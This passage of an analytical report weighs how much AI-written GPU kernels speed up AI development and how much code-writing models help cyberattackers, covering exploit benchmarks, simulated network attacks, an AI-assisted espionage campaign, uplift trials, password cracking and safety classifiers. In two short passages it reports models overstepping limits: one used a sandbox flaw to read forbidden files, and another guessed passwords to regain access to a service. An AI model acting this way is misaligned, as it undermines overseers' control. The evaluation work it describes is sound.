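| 10 | 64 hours | 1.56 |
| 100 | 60.4 hours | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 60 hours | 1.67 |

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 40 hours saves 20 hours, and further improvements can save at most 20 more. A 100-fold speedup on a benchmark therefore helps this user little more than a tenfold one.

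Developers are also rapidly adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. For a developer whose supply grows at that rate, a speedup of 1.25 equals about ten weeks of growth, and the maximum speedup of 1.67 equals about five months.

### One per cent of Gemini's training time

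The clearest published case of an AI-written improvement to training comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced a system that improves programs by trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the system compiles and scores them, and the best correct versions become the starting points for the next round.

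Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the kernel for a large matrix multiplication in its Gemini models. It found a better way to divide the multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 18.7% less time. If that saving was 1% of the total training time, the kernel's share was about 5.3%. If "23%" instead means that the kernel's time fell by 23%, its share was about 4.3%. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%.

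Cutting training time by 1% ends a 90-day run less than a day early. The world's computing capacity grows by the same 1% in about three days. The cut still saves Google a lot of money at its scale, but it would barely change Gemini's release date.

Google DeepMind also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention implementation, but gave no speedup for a whole model and described the savings as a future benefit. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which involves no kernel, recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Since that percentage applies to everything Google runs, the rule probably frees more chip time than the faster Gemini kernel.

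An AI model can tune more than one kernel. On the clusters that Yang and colleagues studied, five operations took about 64% of the GPU time, and on D2K-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average 1.15 times as fast as the experts'. If Astra could improve all five operations by that much, the whole service would run about 1.09 times as fast, a smaller gain than a month of growth in computing capacity. This is only a rough estimate for a developer that already has good kernels, because the 64% and 1.15 figures come from different chips and tasks.

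Faster kernels may matter less than faster kernel writing. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. By Amdahl's law, the time this saves on a whole project depends on how much of the project is kernel work. As an invented example, if a ten-week research project spends three weeks on kernels and an AI model reduces that to half a week, the project takes seven and a half weeks, a speedup of 1.33. AI companies publish little about how their researchers spend their time. But measurements of kernel speed leave out delays such as the two-year wait for a Hopper version of FlashAttention.

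### Kernels inside a working program

Amdahl's law gives the right overall speedup only if s is the kernel's speedup inside the program, which can differ from its speedup on a benchmark. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel for an image-recognition model that was much faster than the original when tested alone but slowed the whole model down. In the test, both kernels read their data from the GPU's main memory. Inside the model, much of the data was already in fast on-chip memory because the previous layer had just produced it, so the new kernel's better way of reading from main memory was of little use.

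Some other kernels failed because they read past the end of an array, which did no visible harm in a test but crashed the full model when the memory beyond the array was off limits. Others sped up how a language model processes the prompt but not how it generates the answer.

Zeng and colleagues built an agent that starts from the running model, finds the slowest parts, writes replacements and keeps only those that make the whole model faster. Across ten tests with language models, the average speedup was 3.91 times on NVIDIA's A100 chip and 6.98 times on the newer H100, though the gains varied widely between models. If replacing some parts of a program makes the whole S times faster, Amdahl's law implies that those parts took at least 1 − 1/S of the original time.

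| Model | Speedup on A100 | Speedup on H100 | Least share of H100 time in the replaced parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.79 | 1.92 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.19 | 2.55 | 61% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1.24 | 7.55 | 87% |
| Mamba (2.8B) | 8.09 | 28.64 | 97% |

Llama and Qwen are Transformers. RecurrentGemma and Mamba use less common designs, and their original programs wasted far more time. All the speedups are measured against ordinary PyTorch without specialised kernels. Zeng and colleagues' attention kernels were competitive with FlashAttention in some settings and slower in others. A company that already uses expert kernels could not expect a gain close to sevenfold.

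The test in *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that company's situation because it began with software that already had expert kernels. It tried two AI-written replacements for one small kernel in SGLang, a program for serving language models to users, while a Llama model answered requests. The results below are for 64 requests at a time.

| Kernel | Time per kernel run | Time to answer |
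|---|---|---|
| Expert kernel from the FlashInfer library | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

The order is the same in both columns, and Xing and colleagues conclude that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system. But both AI-written kernels in this comparison were slower than the original, so the experiment shows that a bad kernel can slow a service down but doesn't show AI speeding one up.

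The slowdowns per run also don't match the slowdowns per answer well. Gemini's kernel added 0.0048 milliseconds per run and 5 milliseconds to the answer, which implies about 1,000 runs. GPT-5's kernel added 0.0135 milliseconds per run and 121 milliseconds to the answer, which implies about 9,000, though the number of runs should have been the same. Each figure is an average of only four requests, so chance may explain part of the mismatch, and the slower kernel may have caused delays elsewhere. The data support the claim that kernel speed affects the service, but they are too rough for estimating the size of the effect.

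Both studies measured models answering requests, not models in training. In a large training run, the chips also spend part of their time exchanging results, which a faster kernel doesn't speed up. But answering requests has become part of AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

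### A 52-fold speedup and the pace of progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

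By Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speedup means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Leading developers' training software is unlikely to be that wasteful. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and is not a real-world training speedup. The figures are useful for comparing one model with another, or a model with a person, on the same task. They show that Claude became far better at this kind of work within a year, but they don't measure how much sooner Anthropic finishes its next model.

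Anthropic's broader figures suggest a real but smaller effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

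Anthropic looked for a matching change in its overall progress and didn't find one. The system card for Mythos 5 compares each Claude model's score on a broad capability index with the historical trend. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 departed from the trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had. If each model were speeding up work on the next by more and more, the gap should have widened. METR reached consistent conclusions from its outside tests, and in July Anthropic said that Opus 5 didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI either.

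Amdahl's law can explain why the pace less than doubled despite the fourfold survey estimate. If AI makes part of the work four times faster, that part must make up two-thirds of the total for the whole to go twice as fast. Bottlenecks at Anthropic suggest that AI does not speed up a good deal of the work. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a constraint, and its researchers have more ideas than they can pursue.

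The finding is limited evidence about kernels, because Anthropic was looking for a doubling. A gain of 10% or 25% from better kernels would fall far below that threshold and would be hard to separate from the effects of more chips and better training methods.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A small gain could still matter if it helped build a better model, which then found the next gain sooner. Cunningham and colleagues modelled this feedback loop and asked when it would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

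By their estimate, a 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research at least 1% more productive, since research productivity and algorithmic efficiency have been growing at about the same rate. A full point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over the same period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they call the calculation very rough. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so the 9% average may understate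 the current effect.

Kernels are unlikely to produce lasting acceleration in this model because their efficiency has a ceiling. As kernels improve, the parts of training that AI doesn't help with take up a larger share of the time, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting acceleration a temporary "growth spurt". Kernel work is a natural place for such a spurt to start because a computer can quickly check whether a new kernel is correct and fast, without the expensive experiments needed to judge a new model design.

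A spurt of progress from faster kernels could still last a long time. Many of the production kernels in Yang and colleagues' tests ran far below the hardware roofline, the theoretical limit on their speed, although no real kernel reaches it. Every new chip and model design also brings new kernels to tune, so the spurt could repeat. But a developer that relies on repeated spurts needs a steady supply of new hardware, so its pace would still depend on chip manufacturing.

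*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress feeds on itself when AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. This can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, so the lack of one doesn't rule it out. Progress can also be very fast without feeding on itself. The length of development cycles and how well improvements carry over to the next model help distinguish self-feeding progress from progress that is only fast. Kernel improvements may carry over poorly. Zeng and colleagues note that their kernels fit the input sizes and conditions they were tuned for, and that a substantially different use needs new measurements and checks.

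### Chips with immature software

The case for concern is strongest where good kernels don't yet exist. Suppose the 100-hour job from the earlier example moves to a new chip where the kernel runs four times slower because nobody has tuned it, and everything else runs as before. The kernel now takes 160 hours and the whole job takes 220. An AI model that wrote a fully tuned version would make the job 2.2 times as fast, equivalent to about eight months of growth in computing capacity. Poor software increases both the kernel's share of the running time and the speedup available from tuning it, and the two effects multiply.

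This is an inference from the arithmetic. None of the studies above measured how much AI-written kernels speed up training on a chip with immature software. The nearest evidence is AMD's rewritten kernel. Shan and colleagues report that it improved a whole service by about 21.8%. By the same calculation as before, the old kernel must have taken at least 18% of the running time, several times the share of Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve's kernel took. But this was one kernel, in a service that answers requests, on a chip that already has a large team working on its software.

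The same lack of software also makes it harder for the model to write fast kernels. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, Xing and colleagues found that GPT-5's matrix multiplication took 0.11 milliseconds in Triton and 0.5 milliseconds in CUDA. The Triton compiler automatically used the chip's newest matrix instructions, while GPT-5 chose older ones when it wrote CUDA, even though the researchers had given it the chip's documentation. They blamed a shortage of examples in its training data. A new chip from a small maker would probably have no mature compiler to compensate for that shortage.

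Newer models are much better, but GPT-6 Astra's winning kernels on the B200 were also in Triton, so the compiler still did part of the work. On the unusual chip in Atrex-Bench, the mid-2026 models fell short on heavy arithmetic. Search systems like AlphaEvolve may do better, since they test each version on the hardware and can learn from the timings. *Adapting AlphaEvolve* applied such a system to encryption code on Google's TPUs, accelerators designed differently from NVIDIA's GPUs, but relied on experts to write the instructions and the evaluator.

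A developer with weak safeguards and unusual chips could therefore gain more from AI-written kernels than Google did from AlphaEvolve's. How much more depends on how bad its existing kernels are and whether the model can improve them without a specialist's help. Anthropic's limit on "non-standard chips" would have the most effect in this situation, which also has the least published evidence.

### The measurement that would settle it

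An AI developer could settle much of the dispute with a trial that randomly assigns comparable teams either to use a leading AI model for kernel work or to rely on existing libraries and their own engineers. Every team would get the same number of chips and the same goal, such as training a new model design to a fixed score. The developer would record the chip-hours and calendar days each team needed, and the share of running time that kernels took at the start. It would run the trial once on NVIDIA GPUs and once on a chip with immature software.

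A cheaper version would take a finished training program, put the old kernels back, and time both on the full set of chips. That would measure the saving in chip time, but not the weeks of engineering or the effect on research. To estimate the effect on research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Since a faster kernel acts like extra chips, one could use the managers' answer about computing power to convert a measured kernel speedup into a rough estimate of how much faster research would go.

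If the teams using AI finished only a few per cent sooner on both kinds of chip, limits on kernel help would do little to slow anyone's AI development. If they finished in half the time on the immature chip, limits could slow development on that chip, and the developer would know which kernels accounted for the difference.

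## What is known about cyber-offence uplift from code-writing models

A randomised trial would be the best way to find out how much AI models help people attack computers. Nearly all the published evidence shows what a model can do, but not what people could have done without it. Researchers give a model a target and record how far it gets alone, or a company catches somebody misusing its model and describes the case.

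The evidence shows that the strongest models became much better at cyberattacks during 2026. It is far less clear how much of that skill reaches actual attackers, and hardly any of the evidence concerns GPU kernels.

### Tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Many serious flaws first appear as a crash, when an unexpected input makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. A crash by itself usually does little harm. To make an exploit, an attacker has to use the memory error to control what the program does next, and modern software has several layers of protection against that. Anthropic's recent system cards include three tests that cover different parts of this process.

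ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers the later part, building an exploit for a known flaw. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that repairs the flaw. The benchmark has 41 flaws and awards up to 16 points, called flags, for steps along the way, so a model that only causes a crash still scores something. Anthropic ran each flaw ten times, for 410 runs in total. In five of the ten runs for each flaw, an automatic message urged the model to continue if it gave up early.

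The OSS-Fuzz test starts at an earlier stage of an attack, because the model has to find the flaw itself. Anthropic built it from a Google project of the same name, which continuously feeds unusual inputs to widely used open-source programs to find bugs. In each run, the model gets one of about 830 entry points into 228 of these programs, all fully patched, with no hints about where to look. A memory crash scores 0.2, and taking control of the program's execution scores 1.0.

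The model gets the most help in the Firefox 147 test. Anthropic, which developed the test with Mozilla, gives it 50 categories of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser. The model must identify the useful crashes and build an exploit that copies a secret it should not be able to read. It gets five attempts from each category, 250 in all. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws, and the test leaves out the sandbox that would confine an intruder in the real browser.

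The results below come from the system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 for Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September). Anthropic obtained all of these results with its safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a memory crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
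| OSS-Fuzz: top scores on about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The July card gives Opus 4.8 a crash rate of 38.5% on OSS-Fuzz, while the June card gives 61.5%. The two numbers add up to 100%, so Anthropic probably printed the share of failures by mistake in July. Using the July card alone would therefore make Opus 5's improvement at finding flaws look more than twice as large as it was.

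The three newest models find flaws about equally often, but they differ widely in how well they exploit them. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 54% of its ExploitBench runs, compared with 32% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. In Firefox, Opus 4.8 reached at least the halfway score in 68.8% of trials but finished only 8.8%.

The same model can score very differently on these tests. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of the Firefox trials, where it started from a collection of crashes, but took full control of only about 2% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, where it started from working, patched software. OSS-Fuzz is closer to an attack on an up-to-date program, while ExploitBench is closer to an attack on people who haven't installed last month's patch, since the patch shows where the flaw was. Many real attacks exploit old flaws, so the higher figures are relevant,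 but they measure how quickly a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack rather than a general ability to break into software.

The Firefox total also counts successful attempts, not distinct exploits. A model can choose which crash to develop, so it may exploit the same few promising bugs from many starting points.

Older tests hid much of this progress. On CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The scores are close, but Mythos 5 produced ten times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since dropped the test as too easy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the same problem in early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, where scores on many of the first benchmarks were close to the maximum, so a large difference in exploit-building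 hardly showed.

These scores are not a direct measure of risk. Public fixes already existed for the flaws in ExploitBench and Firefox 147, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the model may have learned something about them in advance. Whether the model remembered an exploit or worked it out makes no difference to a thief, but it matters to a defender who wants to know about undiscovered flaws. Anthropic quotes an outside assessment that Mythos carried out one exploit technique on which no public information existed. In the September system card, however, Anthropic says that it has yet to see novel offensive capability from Mythos 5.1, and it keeps the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, for systems that still depend on human input in large operations. It adds that the model is getting closer to the upper tier.

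The scores also come from a model most people cannot use. When someone asks the public version, Fable 5.1, for help with an exploit, Opus 4.8 normally answers instead, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. If the safeguards work, the relevant Firefox result for an ordinary user is at most 22 exploits, not 245.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Exploiting one program is rarely enough to take over an organisation. An intruder also has to explore the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and choose what to do next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on these tasks in cyber ranges, which are imitation company networks with deliberate weaknesses.

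Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete solution by a model. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. No model could solve any puzzle of that level before April 2025.

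A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model and published the results, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's system cards contain AISI's findings on the models that followed.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
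| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| June | Mythos 5 | 6 of 10 | Not solved |
| July | Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | Not solved |

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power station. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

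Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six, a difference that could easily arise between equally good models. AISI calls their performance comparable. The jump from April to May is stronger evidence of a real difference because the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a range that no earlier model had solved. Anyone relying on a test of one version of a model should therefore check that people are using that version.

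These ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI gives the model a foothold inside the network and tells it what to achieve. No one defends the network or acts on the suspicious activity that the range records, so a model is not penalized for being noisy. AISI concludes that the strongest models can attack small, weakly protected company networks once they are inside, but it declines to say whether they could beat a well-defended one.

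A harder range, called Doing Life, adds some basic protections. Every machine has antivirus software, outdated network protocols are turned off, and computers must sign their traffic to prevent tampering. No model had solved it by July. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23, and Opus 5 reached step 22, though it was less consistent in the later stages. The protections evidently kept the models from finishing, but the models still got most of the way through the network, which nobody was monitoring.

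AISI also measures progress with time horizons, which relate a model's success rate on tasks to how long they take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted.

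AISI can no longer measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's abilities with its task suite, because the model solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and those tasks take human experts at most 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in the suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years. On its cyber ranges the limit is 100 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving when they reached it. An attacker with more money to spend would therefore probably get somewhat better results than AISI did.

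These tests come closest to measuring uplift when they compare a model's work with the time an expert would need. A model that finishes a 20-hour job alone could save a skilled attacker 20 hours, or let an unskilled one attempt something that was out of reach. But AISI's staff set up the software around the model and gave it a suitable starting point, and the tests don't show whether a novice could do the same.

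CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks with reactive monitoring and employees who differ in how careful they are. Anthropic says it helps assess whether a model could give an inexperienced operator meaningful uplift. On nine of its challenges, the success rate was 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. No novices took part, so any conclusion about what a beginner could do with these models is an inference from what the models did alone.

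### Attacks and contests in the real world

The best-documented case of a serious attacker relying on a code-writing model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

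This case shows that capable attackers find such models useful, but it is poor evidence of how much they gained. A state-sponsored group already has skilled people and could probably have attacked the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly or fewer at a time. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as secret. The account comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check it.

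Company reports are also biased because they include only the misuse that a provider detects on its own service. They miss attackers who run downloadable models on private machines. A rise in reported misuse could mean that there are more attackers or that detection has improved.

AI systems have also broken rules during tests without anybody asking them to. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Such events are relevant to whether developers can control their models, but they are not uplift, since no person was trying to do harm.

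Hacking competitions are a public setting in which people use these tools. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams race to break into specially built systems, much like AISI's puzzles. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) followed the 2025–26 season and found that AI agents now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges. The organisers of one beginners' contest had thought language models too weak to need a policy, but an agent that the researchers built and ran afterwards solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes. At another contest, Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the remaining three, one ran on a physical games console and another required players to trick the organisers in person.

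These contests come closer to measuring uplift than any benchmark, because the competitors are people with their own goals. Macaulay and colleagues report that beginners can now start on problems that would once have stopped them. But nobody assigned teams to use AI or go without it, so some of the AI users' advantage could come from skill, effort or money. The keenest teams may have adopted it first, and at least one reportedly spent about $8,000 on it in a single event. The study also includes only three interviews, and contest puzzles always have a solution, while real targets may not.

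### Trials of people with and without AI

A trial could separate the effect of the model from the ability of the person using it. Companies often mention "uplift studies" in their safety reports, but these can be much less than a trial. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment that combines automated tests, expert attacks and uplift studies. For cyberattacks, the human part consisted of Amazon's own security staff trying to get the model to write malware and find undiscovered flaws. The paper describes no group doing the same work without the model. Such testing can show whether the model's safeguards work, but not how much help the model gives.

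*CyberSecEval 3* (Meta, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, helped people break into practice systems. The participants were 62 Meta employees, about half of them security experts and the rest technical staff without a security background. They worked first with only ordinary tools and the internet, then with the model as well. Meta found no statistically significant improvement. Since everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness may have influenced the result, and Llama 3 is far weaker than the models in AISI's tests. No cyber trial with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

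*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is a better example of the method, from biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use leading language models or a group that had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, both groups attempted the same series of laboratory tasks, which resembled stages of work with viruses. The researchers announced in advance what they would measure, and the investigators judging the results did not know who had used AI.

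Four participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the others (6.6%), so the main result could hardly have shown a moderate effect. On the separate tasks, the AI group did slightly better in four out of five. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a harmful effect and a large benefit. Models that score very well on written biology tests gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory.

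The biology result cannot replace the missing cyber trial, because a novice in a laboratory has to pipette by hand, whereas in a cyberattack the model can run the commands itself. The gap between a model's test score and what a person achieves with its help could therefore be much smaller in cybersecurity, which is a reason to measure it.

A cyber trial with the same design would randomly assign volunteers to attack isolated practice networks. One group would have the internet and existing security tools, a second would also have a publicly available model with its normal safeguards, and a third would have the model without them. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the public release adds, and comparing the last two would show how much help the safeguards block. Beginners and professionals should have separate trials, because a tool that saves a professional an hour may be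 the only way a beginner can finish. The networks should include defenders who respond, and some tasks must be easy enough for people without a model to complete, or the trial will end like the biology one, with only a handful of successes in each group.

Sample size also limits what a trial can detect. Suppose 30% of participants would finish a task unaided and 50% would finish it with AI. A trial would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI raised the rate only to 40%, the trial would need more than 350 per group. Meta's trial had 62 volunteers, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect.

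### How much of this concerns low-level code

All three of Anthropic's exploit tests focus on memory errors. V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine are written largely in C++, and the OSS-Fuzz scores depend on how much control the model gains over a program's memory. ExploitGym, a newer test, has 869 examples, including 181 from V8 and 186 from the Linux kernel. GPU kernel engineers have to avoid many of the same memory errors.

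However, none of these tests involves writing a GPU kernel; the 186 Linux examples concern an operating-system kernel. Anthropic has tested GPU kernel writing and cyber skills separately. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the kernels task appears among the AI research tests, alongside training a language model and writing a compiler. The cyber tests have their own section, divided into subjects such as web applications, cryptography and networks.

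Much of the measured attack skill isn't low-level programming. AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. To complete a 32-step attack, a model mainly has to explore patiently, keep track of what it has found and combine small advantages. According to Anthropic, the group behind the espionage campaign relied mostly on open-source security tools and used little custom malware. Even if training a model to write faster kernels also made it better at memory exploits, that would help with only some of what attackers need.

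### Whether coding skill and attack skill separate

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Even so, Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, and full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, a company cannot make a model much better at programming and expect its attack skills to stay the same.

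Among the most capable models, though, skill at AI research does not fully predict skill at writing exploits. Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and development, which includes kernel engineering, but Mythos 5 produced exploits in 221 of the 250 Firefox trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The pattern is stronger with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes its research ability as equal to or slightly above that of the two earlier models, but it produced nearly twice as many Firefox exploits as Opus 5 and four times as many top scores on OSS-Fuzz.

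The separation between coding and attack ability seems to be specific to building exploits. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as the Mythos models and did at least as well as Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, so it does have offensive ability, although it fell behind again on CyScenarioBench.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused the difference. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training of the Mythos models to show whether they received cyber training that Opus 5 lacked. They could also be larger, or better at sticking with a long and frustrating task. METR's outside tests suggest a general advantage. Given a limited budget in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Opus 5, so it was ahead in performance engineering as well as on exploits. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically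 on similar tasks.

Opus 4.8 collected an average of 5.56 flags per run on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 collected 4.44, but GPT-5.5 did better on the GPU kernels that Zhang and colleagues tested. This is only one pair of models, and Anthropic generally takes other companies' scores from published results, so GPT-5.5 may have run with safeguards that lowered its ExploitBench score. Still, the comparison is some evidence that a kernel benchmark would be a poor way to screen models for cyber risk.

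An AI company could test fairly cheaply whether performance work teaches a model attack skills. It could train a copy of a model further on only GPU kernels, then run both versions on ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. If the copy built no more exploits than the original, there would be much less reason to worry that performance work teaches these skills. If the copy's scores rose sharply, companies would have a reason to treat training on kernels as a cyber risk, although that would still not make the kernels themselves dangerous.

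### Password guessing on GPUs

Offline password guessing, in which the attacker already has a stolen copy of the password hashes, is the one common attack where the GPU kernel performs the harmful step. Guessing at a login page is different because the service can lock the account after a few mistakes. During internal use, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried common passwords to get back in. This was worrying, but a faster kernel would not have helped it.

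Anyone with a stolen password database can already download Hashcat, a free password cracker that has been open source since 2015. It includes tuned GPU kernels for hundreds of hash formats and runs on graphics cards from all the main makers. The fair measure of uplift is therefore an AI-written kernel's speed divided by Hashcat's, not its speed relative to a CPU program or a plain first attempt.

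A moderate gain in speed would change little, as some arithmetic shows. A password of eight characters chosen at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard has 95⁸ possibilities, or about 6.6 quadrillion. Suppose a graphics card can try 100 billion guesses a second against a fast hash and 10,000 a second against a deliberately slow one. Both rates are roughly realistic for a single powerful card.

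| Password and kernel | Fast hash | Deliberately slow hash |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random characters | 18 hours | 21,000 years |
| 8 random characters, kernel 1.15 times as fast | 16 hours | 18,000 years |
| 9 random characters | 73 days | 2 million years |

These are the times to try every possible password; on average, the right guess turns up halfway through. GPT-6 Astra's neural-network kernels beat the experts' by a factor of 1.15, and a speedup of that size saves two hours. Adding one character to the password multiplies the work by 95, and renting a second graphics card doubles the speed without any programming. Common passwords such as "password1" are at risk whatever kernel the thief uses, because guessing programs try them first.

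AI help could matter more where the password-cracking tool Hashcat has no kernel. A company might store its passwords in an unusual format of its own, or a thief might have access to many accelerators that the public tools don't support. A model that wrote a correct first kernel would then provide real uplift. But a home-made format is often weak enough to crack with an ordinary CPU program, and thieves can usually rent common graphics cards that existing tools support. Benchmarks such as KernelBench and D2K-Bench consist mainly of neural-network operations, so they don't show how well models would write the hashing kernels that these rare cases need. A useful test would give a model an unfamiliar but harmless hash function and compare its kernel with one written by a Hashcat developer.

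## Whether providers can tell harmful low-level code from ordinary work

A GPU kernel that tests guesses against an unusual password hash looks the same whether the person requesting it has lost a password or stolen a database. To help one and refuse the other, a provider needs evidence beyond the code, such as the rest of the conversation or the customer's record. It also has to judge millions of requests without a person reading them, and it relies mostly on safety classifiers to do so.

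### How a classifier decides

A safety classifier scores how closely a request, often together with the model's answer, resembles prohibited content. The provider sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. First, a probe screens all traffic using a small calculation on the numbers Claude produces internally as it processes text. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity then goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on examples of forbidden exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse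 possible.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design. A probe with two thresholds settles the clear cases alone and sends only requests that score between the thresholds to a slower, more expensive model.

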